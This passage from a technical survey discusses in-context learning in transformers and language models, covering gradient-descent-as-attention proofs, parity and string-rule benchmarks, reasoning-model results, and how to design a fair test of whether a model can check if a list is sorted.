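The test with fixed signs is good evidence that the transformer does not use nearest neighbour. The query in that test almost always lies in a region with no examples, so a method that copied from nearby points would have made much larger errors.

The last two rows show that the model had not learned least squares in general, since least squares works equally well at any scale. Transformers are also much less precise than simple gradient descent. *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues) found that transformers' squared error stops falling at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude above that of gradient descent.

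Transformers trained on other kinds of functions learned other methods. When only 3 of the 20 weights were nonzero, the model took advantage of the zeros and nearly matched Lasso, a standard method for such problems. With 10 examples, its error was 0.09, compared with 0.08 for Lasso. On random decision trees, it did far better than the usual algorithms. With 100 examples, its error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, or 0.31 when XGBoost received only the signs of the inputs, which are all that these trees use. The comparison favours the transformer because it was trained on millions of trees of exactly this type.

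### One gradient step as a layer of attention

How could a transformer fit a linear function without changing its own weights? The simplest known mechanism is one step of gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. For N examples with inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, the squared error of a list of weights w is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

The direction in which this error falls fastest is −(1/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. At w = 0 the term w·xᵢ disappears, so a step of size η leads to

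w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

and the prediction for the query is

w·x_query = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_query).

An attention layer can compute this sum directly. Attention takes the dot products of the vector at one position in the prompt with the vectors at other positions, then uses them to weight what it collects from those positions. If it takes the dot product of the query with each xᵢ and collects the yᵢ, it produces the sum. This requires linear attention, a simplified form. Ordinary attention first passes the dot products through a softmax, which makes every weight positive.

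Take three labelled points and the query (−1, 1):

| Example | Label yᵢ | xᵢ·x_query | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| (1, −1) | +1 | −2 | −2 |

The products add up to −2, so the answer is −1. Computing the weights first gives the same result. Multiplying each point by its label and adding the results gives the weights (2, 1) + (1, 2) + (1, −1) = (4, 2), and (4, 2)·(−1, 1) = −2. Nearest neighbour would give +1, because the closest example, (1, −1), has that label. A single softmax layer that made the same comparisons would also give +1, since softmax weights can't be negative.

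One gradient step also differs from least squares. On these three points, least squares gives the weights (2/3, 0), which ignore the second coordinate. Both methods predict −1 for (−1, 1), but for (−1, 3) the gradient step predicts +1 and least squares predicts −1.

The sum Σ yᵢxᵢ is also the averaging method that should beat Codex on Wei and colleagues' 16-dimensional test, so one layer of linear attention with suitable weights could in principle beat Codex on it too.

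von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that a linear attention layer can take such a step, and then checked what training produces. They trained a single layer on 10-dimensional linear functions. Its predictions and its errors were almost identical to those of one gradient step with a well-chosen step size. Such a step is in fact the best a single linear layer can do on this kind of problem, according to a proof in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024).

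With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, one step of gradient descent leaves an expected error of 0.34 even with the best step size, compared with 0.0006 for Garg and colleagues' 12-layer model. Deeper networks can take more steps, and von Oswald and colleagues found that they also learn to correct for the shape of the input data, which speeds up the descent.

Transformers may also learn in context by methods other than gradient descent. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes small transformers that relied mainly on an approximation of the exact formula, although in a very simple case. Attention may not be necessary for in-context learning. In *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) trained 13 architectures from scratch, including old recurrent networks without attention, and all of them learned regression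 and classification in context.

### What training provably finds

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that training leads to a solution of this kind, under strong assumptions:

- The model is a single layer of linear attention.
- Training uses infinitely many prompts and infinitely small steps, from a particular type of starting point.
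- The inputs follow a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix Λ in every prompt. (Λ records how widely each coordinate varies and how the coordinates are correlated.)
- The outputs in training are exact linear functions with normally distributed weights.

Training then always reaches the lowest possible error for such a layer. The trained layer's prediction from M examples is

x_query · Γ⁻¹ (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ, where Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ / N) I.

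Here N is the number of examples in each training prompt, tr Λ is the total variance of the coordinates and I is the identity matrix. The sum is the gradient step again. Γ⁻¹ corrects for the spread of the inputs, but this correction stays fixed after training, so it reflects the training prompts rather than the current one.

The layer's excess error over the best linear predictor shrinks in proportion to 1/M + 1/N², so a longer test prompt can't remove all of it. With 20 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 and training prompts of 40 examples, Γ is 1.525 times the identity. Even with unlimited examples at test time, the layer would then predict only 1/1.525, or 66%, of the right value. This scaling doesn't change the sign of the output, so it does no harm when the task is to choose between two labels by that sign.

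A change in the inputs does more damage. If the inputs triple in size, the average of yᵢxᵢ becomes nine times as large, and the fixed correction doesn't compensate, so predictions are nine times too large. Garg and colleagues' full transformer had trouble with the same change. Training on inputs with varied spreads did not solve this problem for the single layer. It did help larger GPT-2-type models, but they still did worse than least squares on the largest inputs, and their errors rose sharply when a prompt held more examples than any in training.

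### The gap to language models

None of these results shows that a pretrained language model runs gradient descent when given a list of labelled points. Garg and colleagues' model was trained only on prompts containing linear functions, so it had only to infer the weights. A language model must also infer what kind of rule produced the labels, and it receives the numbers as tokens. Fitting 16 arbitrary weights would presumably help it predict very little of its training text.

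Garg and colleagues left open how far large language models learn in this way, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their mechanism to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, argue that tailored training on synthetic tasks shows what the architecture can implement but not what pretrained models do.

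The synthetic results are more useful for explaining failures. Like Visa's success with a small Llama model, they suggest that a large model's failure to fit a linear rule comes from its training rather than the basic design of transformers.

#### A classifier attached to a language model

In *TART*, Bhatia, Narayan and colleagues (2023) tested this idea by combining the two kinds of model. They first asked why in-context learning was less accurate than fine-tuning on the same examples. For each task, they trained logistic regression on a language model's internal representations of the texts. If fine-tuning scores 90%, logistic regression 84% and in-context learning 60%, for example, the representations account for 6 points of the 30-point gap, and the model's failure to use the information in them accounts for the other 24. In tests on six tasks, this failure accounted for up to 79% of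 the gap.

They then trained a separate transformer with 22 million parameters only on synthetic logistic regression problems with 16 coordinates. It received the language model's representations, compressed to 16 numbers per text, along with the labels. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, who smoothed decision boundaries by fine-tuning, they did not change the language model's weights.

Across 14 language tasks and three model families, the combination beat ordinary in-context learning by 18.4 points and came within 3.1 points of full fine-tuning. On RAFT, a benchmark of practical classification tasks, it raised the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo to 63.4%, compared with 59.5% for the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM with ordinary prompting. The same module also worked on images and speech, using representations from other models.

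So these language models' representations contained information that a linear classifier could use but the models did not. The reason is less certain, because a model that favours one label word will score badly in context however good its representations are, while logistic regression fits its own cutoff. The 79% may therefore include label biases as well as a failure to learn the boundary. The language models were also small, with at most 6 billion parameters.

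#### Linear rules inside the model's own representations

Xiong and colleagues studied eight newer models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They took sentences about everyday moral situations, recorded a model's internal representation of each, and labelled each sentence by which side of a plane its representation fell on. The model was then given the sentences with these labels and had to label another. This is linear classification again, but the coordinates come from the model's own representations, and the labels need not match any familiar category.

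Accuracy rose quickly with more examples when the split followed one of the directions in which the representations varied most. The models hardly learned splits along directions with little variation, such as those ranked 128th or 512th by variation, even from hundreds of examples.

The researchers compared the models' answers with those of six simple learning rules applied to the same representations. The best match was a prototype rule, which averages the examples of each class and gives a query the label of the nearer average. Some of the other rules classified more accurately, so the models again did not use all the useful information in the representations.

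When each class has the same number of examples, the difference between the two class averages points in the direction of Σ yᵢxᵢ, as does a single gradient step from zero. The prototype rule and the gradient step can then differ only in where they place the cutoff. Xiong and colleagues tested a different gradient method, which updates after every example in proportion to its error. Their comparison therefore counts against that method but not against a single step from zero.

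Averaging would also explain why weak directions are hard to learn. Suppose the labels depend on one direction and an irrelevant direction has 10 times its variance. Chance differences between the class averages in the irrelevant direction then outweigh the real difference until there are about 160 examples, or about 16,000 if the variance is 100 times as large.

Yousefi, Betthauser and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding In-Context Learning*, studied the internal representations of Llama-2 70B and Vicuna 13B. Each prompt gave two to eight points on a straight line and asked for the y-coordinate of another. Two points determine a line, but the models made smaller errors when given more. With more points, a classifier trained on the representations also identified the slope more accurately, and the two improvements were correlated.

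This suggests that the models represent something like the slope, but doesn't show that they use it to answer. The experiment had only 16 lines with 8 slopes. A classifier could have recognised particular lines by their typical heights, which gets easier as the prompt lists more points.

### Rules outside the training range

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether transformers trained on some functions could learn others in context. They trained small transformers on linear functions of 10 variables whose weight vectors pointed within a fixed angle of a chosen direction, then tested the models on functions whose weight vectors pointed in any direction.

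Below an angle of about 120°, the models did well only on functions like those in training. Above it, they did about equally well on all functions, including those that pointed the opposite way. For linear classification, the threshold was about 135°. Changing the number of layers or variables did not move the 120° threshold.

The training range was wider than the angles suggest. In 10 dimensions, 94% of all directions lie within 120° of a given one, and more than 99% lie within 135°. Training on half of all directions was not enough. Still, the functions left out were up to 60° away from any in training, and an ideal statistician who believed that the training range covered all possible functions would have got them wrong.

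Specialised models beat least squares when given few examples of functions like those in their training data, because they had already learned the approximate direction of the functions' weight vectors.

The models fail when the training weights leave out a direction completely. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested transformers on weights at right angles to all those in training. Goddard and colleagues report that these transformers did not generalise, although least squares would have worked on the same weights.

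### Interference from earlier examples

The tests above all use one rule per prompt. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) switched rules partway through the prompt. They trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions of two variables, with only one type in each training prompt. In the main test, the model saw up to 20 examples of a linear function, then up to 20 of an unrelated quadratic function, and had to predict the quadratic function's value for a new input.

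More linear examples generally meant larger errors, while more quadratic examples reduced them, though each one helped less than the last. A single gradient step from zero would have the same weakness, since it sums over every example, including outdated ones.

Recovery also depended on the order of training. Models trained on linear functions first and quadratic ones afterwards recovered fastest, and models trained on both in random order recovered least. The fastest models had also become noticeably worse at linear functions, so they may have been less easily misled by the linear option rather than more flexible. Rød and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as a measure of how frontier models behave, since the training text of those models contains changes of topic and pattern throughout.

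## Parity, substring and other yes-or-no checks on strings

A hidden rule can also apply to strings of symbols, where the label may depend on every character. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested four language models on nine such tasks, eight of them with yes-or-no answers. The prompts contained 0 to 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions. De Wynter concluded that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. The evidence that it isn't robust is weaker than it looks, because most of the prompts stated the rule, so they tested more than learning from examples, and a cap on answer length probably caused part of the largest failure.

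Three of the tasks show the range:

- Parity: the label is 1 if the string has an even number of zeros. `10010` has three zeros, so its label is 0.
- Pattern matching: the label is 1 if the string contains `abcabb`. The label of `cabcabba` is 1.
- Reversal: the label is 1 if the part after the # repeats the part before it in reverse order. The label of `gfx % chtte # chtte % gfx` is 1, where "gfx" and "chtte" each count as one symbol.

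The other tasks include following a path through a maze and checking the balance of a vending machine. In a task called Stack, the model checks whether one string becomes another after a series of operations that add or remove symbols at one end.

### A strict definition of learning

De Wynter's definition adapts a standard one from learning theory, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A learner f sees examples from one distribution of inputs, P. It has learned the rule if its share of errors on a new dataset E is very probably small,

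Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

even when E comes from a different distribution, Q. Valiant's version also has to hold for every distribution, but there the examples and the test inputs come from the same one.

Taken literally, the changed definition requires a learner to answer correctly on every possible string. If the learner gets even one string wrong, some Q produces only that string, and the learner's error on that Q is 100%. Hardly any practical method could meet this requirement, so it is more useful to ask how quickly accuracy falls as Q moves away from P.

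De Wynter measured this with five levels of distribution shift, meaning a difference between how the examples and the queries were generated. A small random machine produced each string symbol by symbol, and its probabilities changed by 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 or 0.85. This also made the strings longer in most tasks. The average length rose from 40 to 179 characters in pattern matching and from 86 to 567 in reversal, but stayed at 17 or 18 in parity. A model that had learned the rule could therefore still fail, because longer strings take more work to check.

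De Wynter also made 5% of the labels wrong on purpose, as a guard against memorised answers. A model that gives the true label for a share a of the strings then has an expected score of

0.95a + 0.05(1 − a) = 0.05 + 0.9a.

Perfect knowledge of the rule gives 95%, and a score of 80% means that the model was right about 83% of the time.

### Scores and classical baselines

The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5-MoE, all from 2023 and 2024. The table gives the best average across the models from any combination of prompt type and number of examples. The averages for Stack and reversal leave out Mixtral, which ran out of room for the prompt or answer.

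| Task | Best average | Best single model | Best classical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 94% | 96% | 87% (kNN) |
| Parity | 80% | 90% | 95% (small neural network) |
| Stack | 73% | 92% | 72% (kNN) |
| Reversal | 61% | 77% | 72% (kNN) |

Pattern matching was nearly solved. Most of the best averages needed 50 or 100 examples, far more than the handful people often put in a prompt.

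The classical methods and the language models each had an advantage in this comparison. The classical methods trained on 2,000 examples, 20 times as many as the longest prompt held. The language models usually had a description of the rule, which the classical methods had to find from labels alone.

### Instructions made of random words

The parity instructions state that an even number of zeros means label 1, so the model only has to apply the rule. Some prompts also included the code that generated the strings, others used instructions the model had revised itself, and others added worked reasoning. Only one of the five main types of prompt gave examples without instructions, and it produced none of the best averages in the table.

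In a more informative test of learning from examples, de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, such as "Every zumpus is a shumpus", and left the examples as they were.

| Task | Best average, ordinary prompts | Best average, random words |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 80% | 80% |
| Pattern matching | 94% | 92% |
| Completing a maze | 77% | 74% |
| Stack | 73% | 56% |
| Reversal | 61% | 51% |

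De Wynter's explanation is that the instructions become a smaller part of the evidence as examples accumulate. That fits the first three tasks, where nonsense instructions eventually worked as well as meaningful ones, or nearly as well. On Stack, nonsense instructions still worked much worse, and on reversal the models were guessing.

Even the first three scores may overstate how much the models learned. In a separate test, GPT-4o received examples that all had the same label, which can't show what separates the two classes. Without instructions, it averaged 48%, compared with 47% when the examples had both labels. These averages include very short prompts that often produced no usable answer, so GPT-4o may still have learned something from 100 examples. The sample prompts for parity and pattern matching in the paper's appendix end with a query identical to one of the examples. If that happened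 in the real tests too, the models could sometimes have answered correctly by copying that example's label.

The main tests used the same examples for every query, so their millions of predictions depend on a few sets of examples. When de Wynter drew new examples for each query, GPT-4o's average fell from 48% to 43%.

### Why parity is hard to learn from examples

A score of 80% on parity is surprising, because most simple learning methods fail on it. Changing one character reverses the label, so the strings most similar to the query have the opposite label. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, studied a version in which the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain positions are 1, and the learner has to find out which positions count.

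With two counted bits this is XOR, the arrangement on which logistic regression failed in the GPT-3 tests. It also defeats a single gradient step. Write the bits as +1 and −1, and let the label be +1 if they differ:

| Point x | Label y | yx |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1 | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | +1 | (1, −1) |
| (−1, 1) | +1 | (−1, 1) |

The last column adds up to (0, 0), so the step leaves every weight at zero. Neither bit alone gives any information about the label.

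Taking more steps doesn't help much when many positions count, because the number of steps gradient descent needs grows exponentially with the number of counted positions. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings, so a learner that has identified 19 of 20 counted positions still scores 50%. Gradient descent relies on small improvements, and there are none until the rule is exactly right.

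Predicting a string's label from the most similar example works only if few positions affect the label. When 2 of 10 positions matter, the closest example usually matches the query on both, and nearest neighbour scored 81.7%. It scored 55.3% when 3 of 20 positions mattered.

Yet parity is easy to solve with Gaussian elimination, which treats the examples as equations. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for positions that count and 0 for the others, and suppose the examples are 110, 011 and 100, all with label 1. They give s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₁ = 1, with sums taken modulo 2 (so 1 + 1 = 0). So s₂ = 0 and s₃ = 1, and the first and third positions count. Gaussian elimination needs only slightly more examples than there are positions.

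Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on many rules of one type, as Garg and colleagues had done with linear functions. The transformers reached 100% accuracy on rules such as "the second and seventh bits are 1 and the sixth is 0", and 86.4% on linear thresholds with whole-number weights. On parity, they were still near 50% after 139 examples. Even when the parity depended on only 2 of 10 bits, they scored 53.7%, while a small neural network trained by gradient descent on the same number of examples scored 100%. One possible reason is that Gaussian elimination has to work step by step, while a transformer processes its input in parallel, but the researchers leave the cause open.

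The transformers did learn parity with a few counted positions when each prompt began with helpful examples, each with a 1 in one counted position and 0 everywhere else. So a transformer can store and apply a parity rule but has difficulty finding it from random strings.

These results cast doubt on the parity scores in de Wynter's test. A small neural network reached the maximum of 95% in that test, while the one in Bhattamishra and colleagues' test was at chance on 20 random bits. De Wynter's network had 2,000 examples instead of 139, but that should help little with random strings. De Wynter's strings were not fully random, since each character depended on the one before, and some may have appeared in both training and test data. Something evidently made the labels easier to predict, and the language models may have used it too, so their 80% is not good evidence that they counted zeros.

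### Pretrained models and nearest neighbour

Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B on strings of 5, 7 and 15 bits, with 100 different rules of each type. The models were told to learn the rule from the examples but were not told its type. On two types, "all of these conditions hold" and "most of these bits are 1", all three models did at least as well as nearest neighbour on strings of up to 7 bits, and GPT-4 did slightly better than nearest neighbour on 15 bits. On parity, the models did better than guessing and about as well as nearest neighbour.

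The shorter strings are a weak test because a model can often copy the label from an identical example. There are only 32 different 5-bit strings, so after 49 random examples, about 79% of new queries repeat one already shown. With 7 bits, about 32% do. With 15 bits, repeats are very rare, so GPT-4's small lead there is the most useful result.

The researchers showed that pretraining on text produces components that can implement nearest neighbour, though they don't claim that the models used this method. They froze GPT-2's weights, attached new input and output layers, and trained only those layers on a task whose labels followed the nearest-neighbour rule. The model became almost perfect at the task, while a frozen transformer with random weights did little better than chance. In 8 to 10 of GPT-2's attention heads, most of the attention went to the label of the closest example.

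GPT-4 can also choose between rules. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) gave it examples that fitted both a simple and a complex Boolean rule, and its answers followed the simple one. When the examples fitted only the complex rule, its answers followed that instead. Nearest neighbour has no such bias towards simple rules. However, the experiment had only 50 prompts of each kind.

### Written reasoning under shift

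Some of de Wynter's prompts used chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, and included worked steps to imitate in each example. These prompts gave the best average accuracy on four of the nine tasks, including Stack and reversal. But their accuracy also fell the most under shift, by about 6 points between the first level and the last, compared with about 2 for other prompts. The drop for GPT-4o was about 11 points.

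De Wynter suggests that worked steps make a model depend more on the kind of strings it has seen. A simpler explanation for at least part of the loss is that the models could write no more than 1,024 tokens. In pattern matching, the worked steps include a comment of roughly 20 tokens on every character, so a model that imitates them has room for about 50 characters. The average string had 40 characters without shift, 62 at the third level of shift and 179 at the last. On the longer strings, the model would run out of tokens before it reached a label, and a missing label counted as a wrong answer.

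The split between wrong and unparseable answers supports this explanation:

| Type of prompt | Unparseable counted as wrong | Unparseable left out |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 43% | 53% |
| Description | 53% | 56% |
| Description and code | 53% | 58% |
| Description revised by the model | 52% | 57% |
| Written reasoning | 46% | 56% |

These are averages over all tasks, models and numbers of examples. With written reasoning, about 18% of answers had no usable label (1 − 46/56). When de Wynter excluded those answers, the special weakness under shift was hard to see. Excluding them probably overcorrects, because they are likely to come from the longest and hardest strings. Still, the original figures can't show that reasoning made the models worse at recognising the rule.

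The worked steps in the printed pattern-matching prompt also contain a mistake. After a mismatch, they clear the tally and move on without checking whether the mismatched character could start a new match. In `aabcabb`, the second "a" clears the tally, so a model that followed the steps exactly would miss the `abcabb` that begins there and give the wrong label.

### Reasoning models on rules shown only by examples

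De Wynter left out reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before they answer, but expected them to do better and still be brittle under distribution shift. Two studies from 2025 found little or no benefit from reasoning when a model has to find a rule from examples.

*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with answers given after written reasoning in 16 ordinary models. The nine datasets included grid puzzles, functions on lists and translation into artificial languages. Direct answers scored 5.1 points higher on average. The researchers varied the number of examples on two of the datasets, and the gap grew as the number increased.

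To find out why, they had models write irrelevant text before answering, either Shakespeare's sonnets or a countdown. Accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer, so merely separating the examples from the answer lowers accuracy. But on two datasets filler did less harm than real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning must have hurt as well. The models were worse at stating the rule than at applying it. On one translation task, the models could both state and apply the rule in only 5.3% of cases, but answered 16.7% correctly with written reasoning. Many right answers therefore came with a wrong rule, much as Claude's predictions sometimes fitted the data when its formula did not.

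Zheng and colleagues then tested three reasoning models on three of the datasets:

| Model | Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Direct answer | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Long reasoning | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct answer | 26.5% |
| o1-mini | Long reasoning | 18.7% |
| QwQ-32B | Long reasoning | 13.5% |

The two DeepSeek models did equally well, and they offer the fairest comparison because they share a base model. The low scores of o1-mini and QwQ-32B may be due to size as much as to reasoning. Results also varied by task, and o1-mini scored highest on the grid puzzles.

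*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger disadvantage for reasoning models. The models read short records of games such as chess and blackjack and had to state the hidden rules. Most models found over 90% of the ordinary rules. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55–65% of the time, and the reasoning models less than 25%. But the DeepSeek-R1 tested was a 32-billion-parameter version, far smaller than V3, and GPT-4o was both one of the models tested and the judge of whether each stated rule was correct. These problems account less well for the poor results of o3, a large reasoning model.

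Reasoning helps more when the model can check its guesses. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), a language model proposes short programs that might explain the labels, and the system keeps the one that fits best. This avoids the problem that parity poses for gradient descent, because a program can express the whole rule at once. In one case the model proposed that the labels marked prime numbers, and a standard primality test matched every label. Primes are a familiar idea, though, so this success is partly task recognition.

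All the reasoning models in the two unfavourable studies date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so these studies are poor evidence about what models can do at the end of 2026.

### Shift also defeats fine-tuning

De Wynter attributes the weakness under distribution shift to in-context learning itself, arguing that the model infers the task anew from each prompt instead of storing it in its weights. If so, models fine-tuned on the same examples should lose less accuracy under shift. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* with 18 open models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters.

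The models received up to 1,024 strings from an artificial language, either in the prompt or as training data, with no instructions or labels. The researchers then measured how well each model's probabilities separated new strings of the language from ungrammatical ones, some only a few edits away from a valid string. Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers avoids unparseable responses.

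On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning was usually better than in-context learning. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the original. De Wynter's classical methods also lost accuracy under distribution shift on every task they were tested on except parity, so they don't meet the strict definition of learning either.

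Ghosh and colleagues found that in-context learning was less robust than fine-tuning to changes in the model's size and family and in the tokens that made up the language's alphabet. Fine-tuning worked about equally well across all of these. The dependence on tokens agrees with what Niu and colleagues found for patterns of rare tokens.

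## Checking whether a list is sorted

In a sorting check, as in parity, every element can affect the label, but the rule is much simpler to apply. A list is sorted if every neighbouring pair is in order, so a correct check of n numbers takes n − 1 comparisons, or four for a list of five. The comparisons don't depend on each other, so a transformer could in principle make them all in parallel and then check that every pair passed. Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers perfectly learned rules of this form, which require every condition in a set to hold.

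A fair test is hard to design because random lists are rarely sorted. The tester therefore has to construct both sorted and unsorted lists, and the choice of unsorted lists determines what the test measures.

### Shortcuts and near misses

Suppose half the lists are sorted and the other half are in a random unsorted order. A model that only checks whether the first number is the smallest is right on every sorted list. Of the 120 possible orders of five numbers, 24 begin with the smallest, and one of those is the sorted order. The model therefore wrongly accepts 23 of the 119 unsorted orders and correctly rejects the other 96, or 80.7%. Its overall accuracy is (100 + 80.7)/2, or about 90%.

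Suppose the tester makes each unsorted list by swapping one neighbouring pair in a sorted list. Only one of the four possible swaps moves the smallest number from the front, so the same shortcut identifies a quarter of the unsorted lists and scores 62.5% overall.

| Shortcut | Score against random unsorted lists | Score against one neighbouring swap |
|---|---|---|
| First number is below the last | 75.2% | 50% |
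| First number is the smallest | 90.3% | 62.5% |
| First is the smallest and last is the largest | 97.9% | 75% |
| First three of the four pairs are in order | 98.3% | 87.5% |

A random unsorted list of five numbers has about two neighbouring pairs out of order, so a model that checks only some of the pairs usually finds one. Swapping two neighbours in a sorted list puts exactly one pair out of order. If half the test lists are sorted and the rest have one such swap, a model that compares only k of the n − 1 neighbouring pairs in a list of n numbers, and makes no other mistakes, scores 50% + 50% × k/(n − 1) on average. Its score therefore indicates how much of the list it checks.

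The examples in the prompt need to include near misses too. Suppose the prompt labels [4, 9, 17, 23, 31] and [7, 13, 20, 26, 44] True, and [12, 5, 28, 19, 40] and [2, 8, 11, 36, 35] False. These four lists rule out the first two shortcuts in the table but not the third, which gives True for the query [3, 15, 14, 29, 38] when the right answer is False.

In a near miss, the swapped numbers are always next to each other in size, so an error could mean that the model skipped the pair or that it misjudged which number was larger. The tester can distinguish these by asking the model to compare the same two numbers on their own.

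### What the labels give away

With True and False as labels, a model hardly needs to learn the task from the examples. It may favour one of the two words, but the larger problem is task recognition. Two randomly ordered lists of five different numbers would both be sorted only once in 14,400 times, so the inputs alone suggest that order matters, even if the labels are scrambled. The model then only has to guess that True means "sorted".

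Three changes would make the test more demanding:

- Unrelated labels: with Foo and Bar, the model needs the examples, but one labelled list of each kind is enough to show which word means "sorted".
- Flipped labels: True stands for unsorted lists. The conflict is milder than calling a good review negative, because True could also mean "contains an error".
- An unfamiliar order: the tester invents a ranking of ten letters, say one that begins q, d, m, a. Then "q, m, a" is sorted and "d, q, a" is not, and the model has to work out the ranking from the examples.

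A sorting check requires the model to learn much of the rule only if the order is unfamiliar. To recover a ranking of ten letters from sorted lists, a learner must see each of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking. If each list has five letters, a random sorted list contains a given pair with probability (5 × 4)/(10 × 9), or 2/9. The chance that 16 sorted examples all miss a given pair is (7/9)¹⁶, or 1.8%, so they determine the full ranking in about 85% of prompts. Each list should leave out some letters, because only one ordering of all ten is sorted and the model could simply match it.

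Models can have trouble even with a known order if it is rare. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82% accuracy) and descending order (80%), but it was far worse at putting words in reverse alphabetical order (32%) than in alphabetical order. In a large collection of web text, mentions of alphabetical order were about 150 times as common as mentions of the reverse, while the two orders for numbers were about equally common. The prompts named the order, so GPT-4 didn't have to infer it. An invented order would probably be harder still.

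### The nearest published tests

There seem to be no published experiments in which a language model sees lists labelled sorted or unsorted and has to label another. The closest task is Order Check, from the in-context learning benchmark *ICLEval* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024). Each of its eight examples is a pair of strings, labelled False if their elements are in the same order and True if the second string reverses the first.

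Order Check is easier than a sorting check because the model can normally solve it by comparing the first elements of the two strings, without knowing any numerical or alphabetical order. The model still has to learn from the examples that True means "reversed", which is not the obvious choice.

A second task in the benchmark, Duplication Check, tests whether any element appears twice. A list of five has ten pairs that could match, while a sorting check needs four comparisons and Order Check needs one. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, ran both benchmark tasks on three newer small models, listed last in the table.

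| Model | Order Check | Duplication Check |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 67% | 59% |
| LLaMA-65B | 97% | 61% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 99% | 85% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 78% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 98% | 69% |

Guessing would score 50% on either Order Check or Duplication Check. A 4-billion-parameter model now solves Order Check completely, but Duplication Check remains difficult at that size. The number of comparisons may explain the difference, in which case a sorting check might be between them in difficulty. This is speculative, because both tasks require checking whether elements are the same, while a sorting check requires finding which is larger.

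Saglam and Kalogerias also tried to improve the scores by adjusting the model's numerical representation of the prompt until the model gave the examples' labels a higher probability. On Duplication Check, this made Qwen3-4B much more confident in the examples' labels but raised its accuracy only from 73% to 75%, so the model can evidently answer True or False with confidence without having learned the rule.

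Chen and colleagues tested ten models in both base and chat versions, and the chat version did worse on Order Check in eight of the ten pairs. For Mistral-7B, the base version scored 98% and the chat version 72%. This agrees with the evidence that instruction tuning often makes models worse at adjusting to a prompt. However, the researchers prompted the chat models without the usual conversation markers, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

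Familiar concepts are not always easy for a model to learn from examples. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* tested GPT-3 on a different set of True-or-False rules, which applied to strings of five words. There were 29 types of rule, such as "contains a digit" or "the second word is 'fire'", and GPT-3 scored above 90% on only five. Giving it up to 128 examples or letting it reason in writing did not help significantly. After fine-tuning on 300 examples, it passed 90% on 20 types.

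The researchers also found that random strings were not enough to identify the rule. They had to add near misses, for example by moving "fire" from second place to the end. A sorted list with one pair swapped serves the same purpose.

### Sorting as indirect evidence

More evidence exists on sorting itself, which is harder than checking. A model that sorts reliably could check a list by sorting it and looking for differences, but a model that can check a list may not be able to sort it. A badly scrambled list is also harder to sort but easier to check. In *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025), a model trained with one of the methods to sort four numbers was less accurate on lists that needed more swaps.

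*SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) tested seven models on lists of 2 to 256 items, including whole numbers, decimals, English words and random strings. The prompts contained an instruction but no examples. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and the overall score also depends on whether the answer was a valid list.

| Model | Order of the output | Same items as the input | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.977 |
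| GPT-4o | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.914 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.962 | 0.891 | 0.819 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.915 | 0.716 | 0.704 |
| DeepSeek-r1 (70B) | 0.887 | 0.677 | 0.524 |

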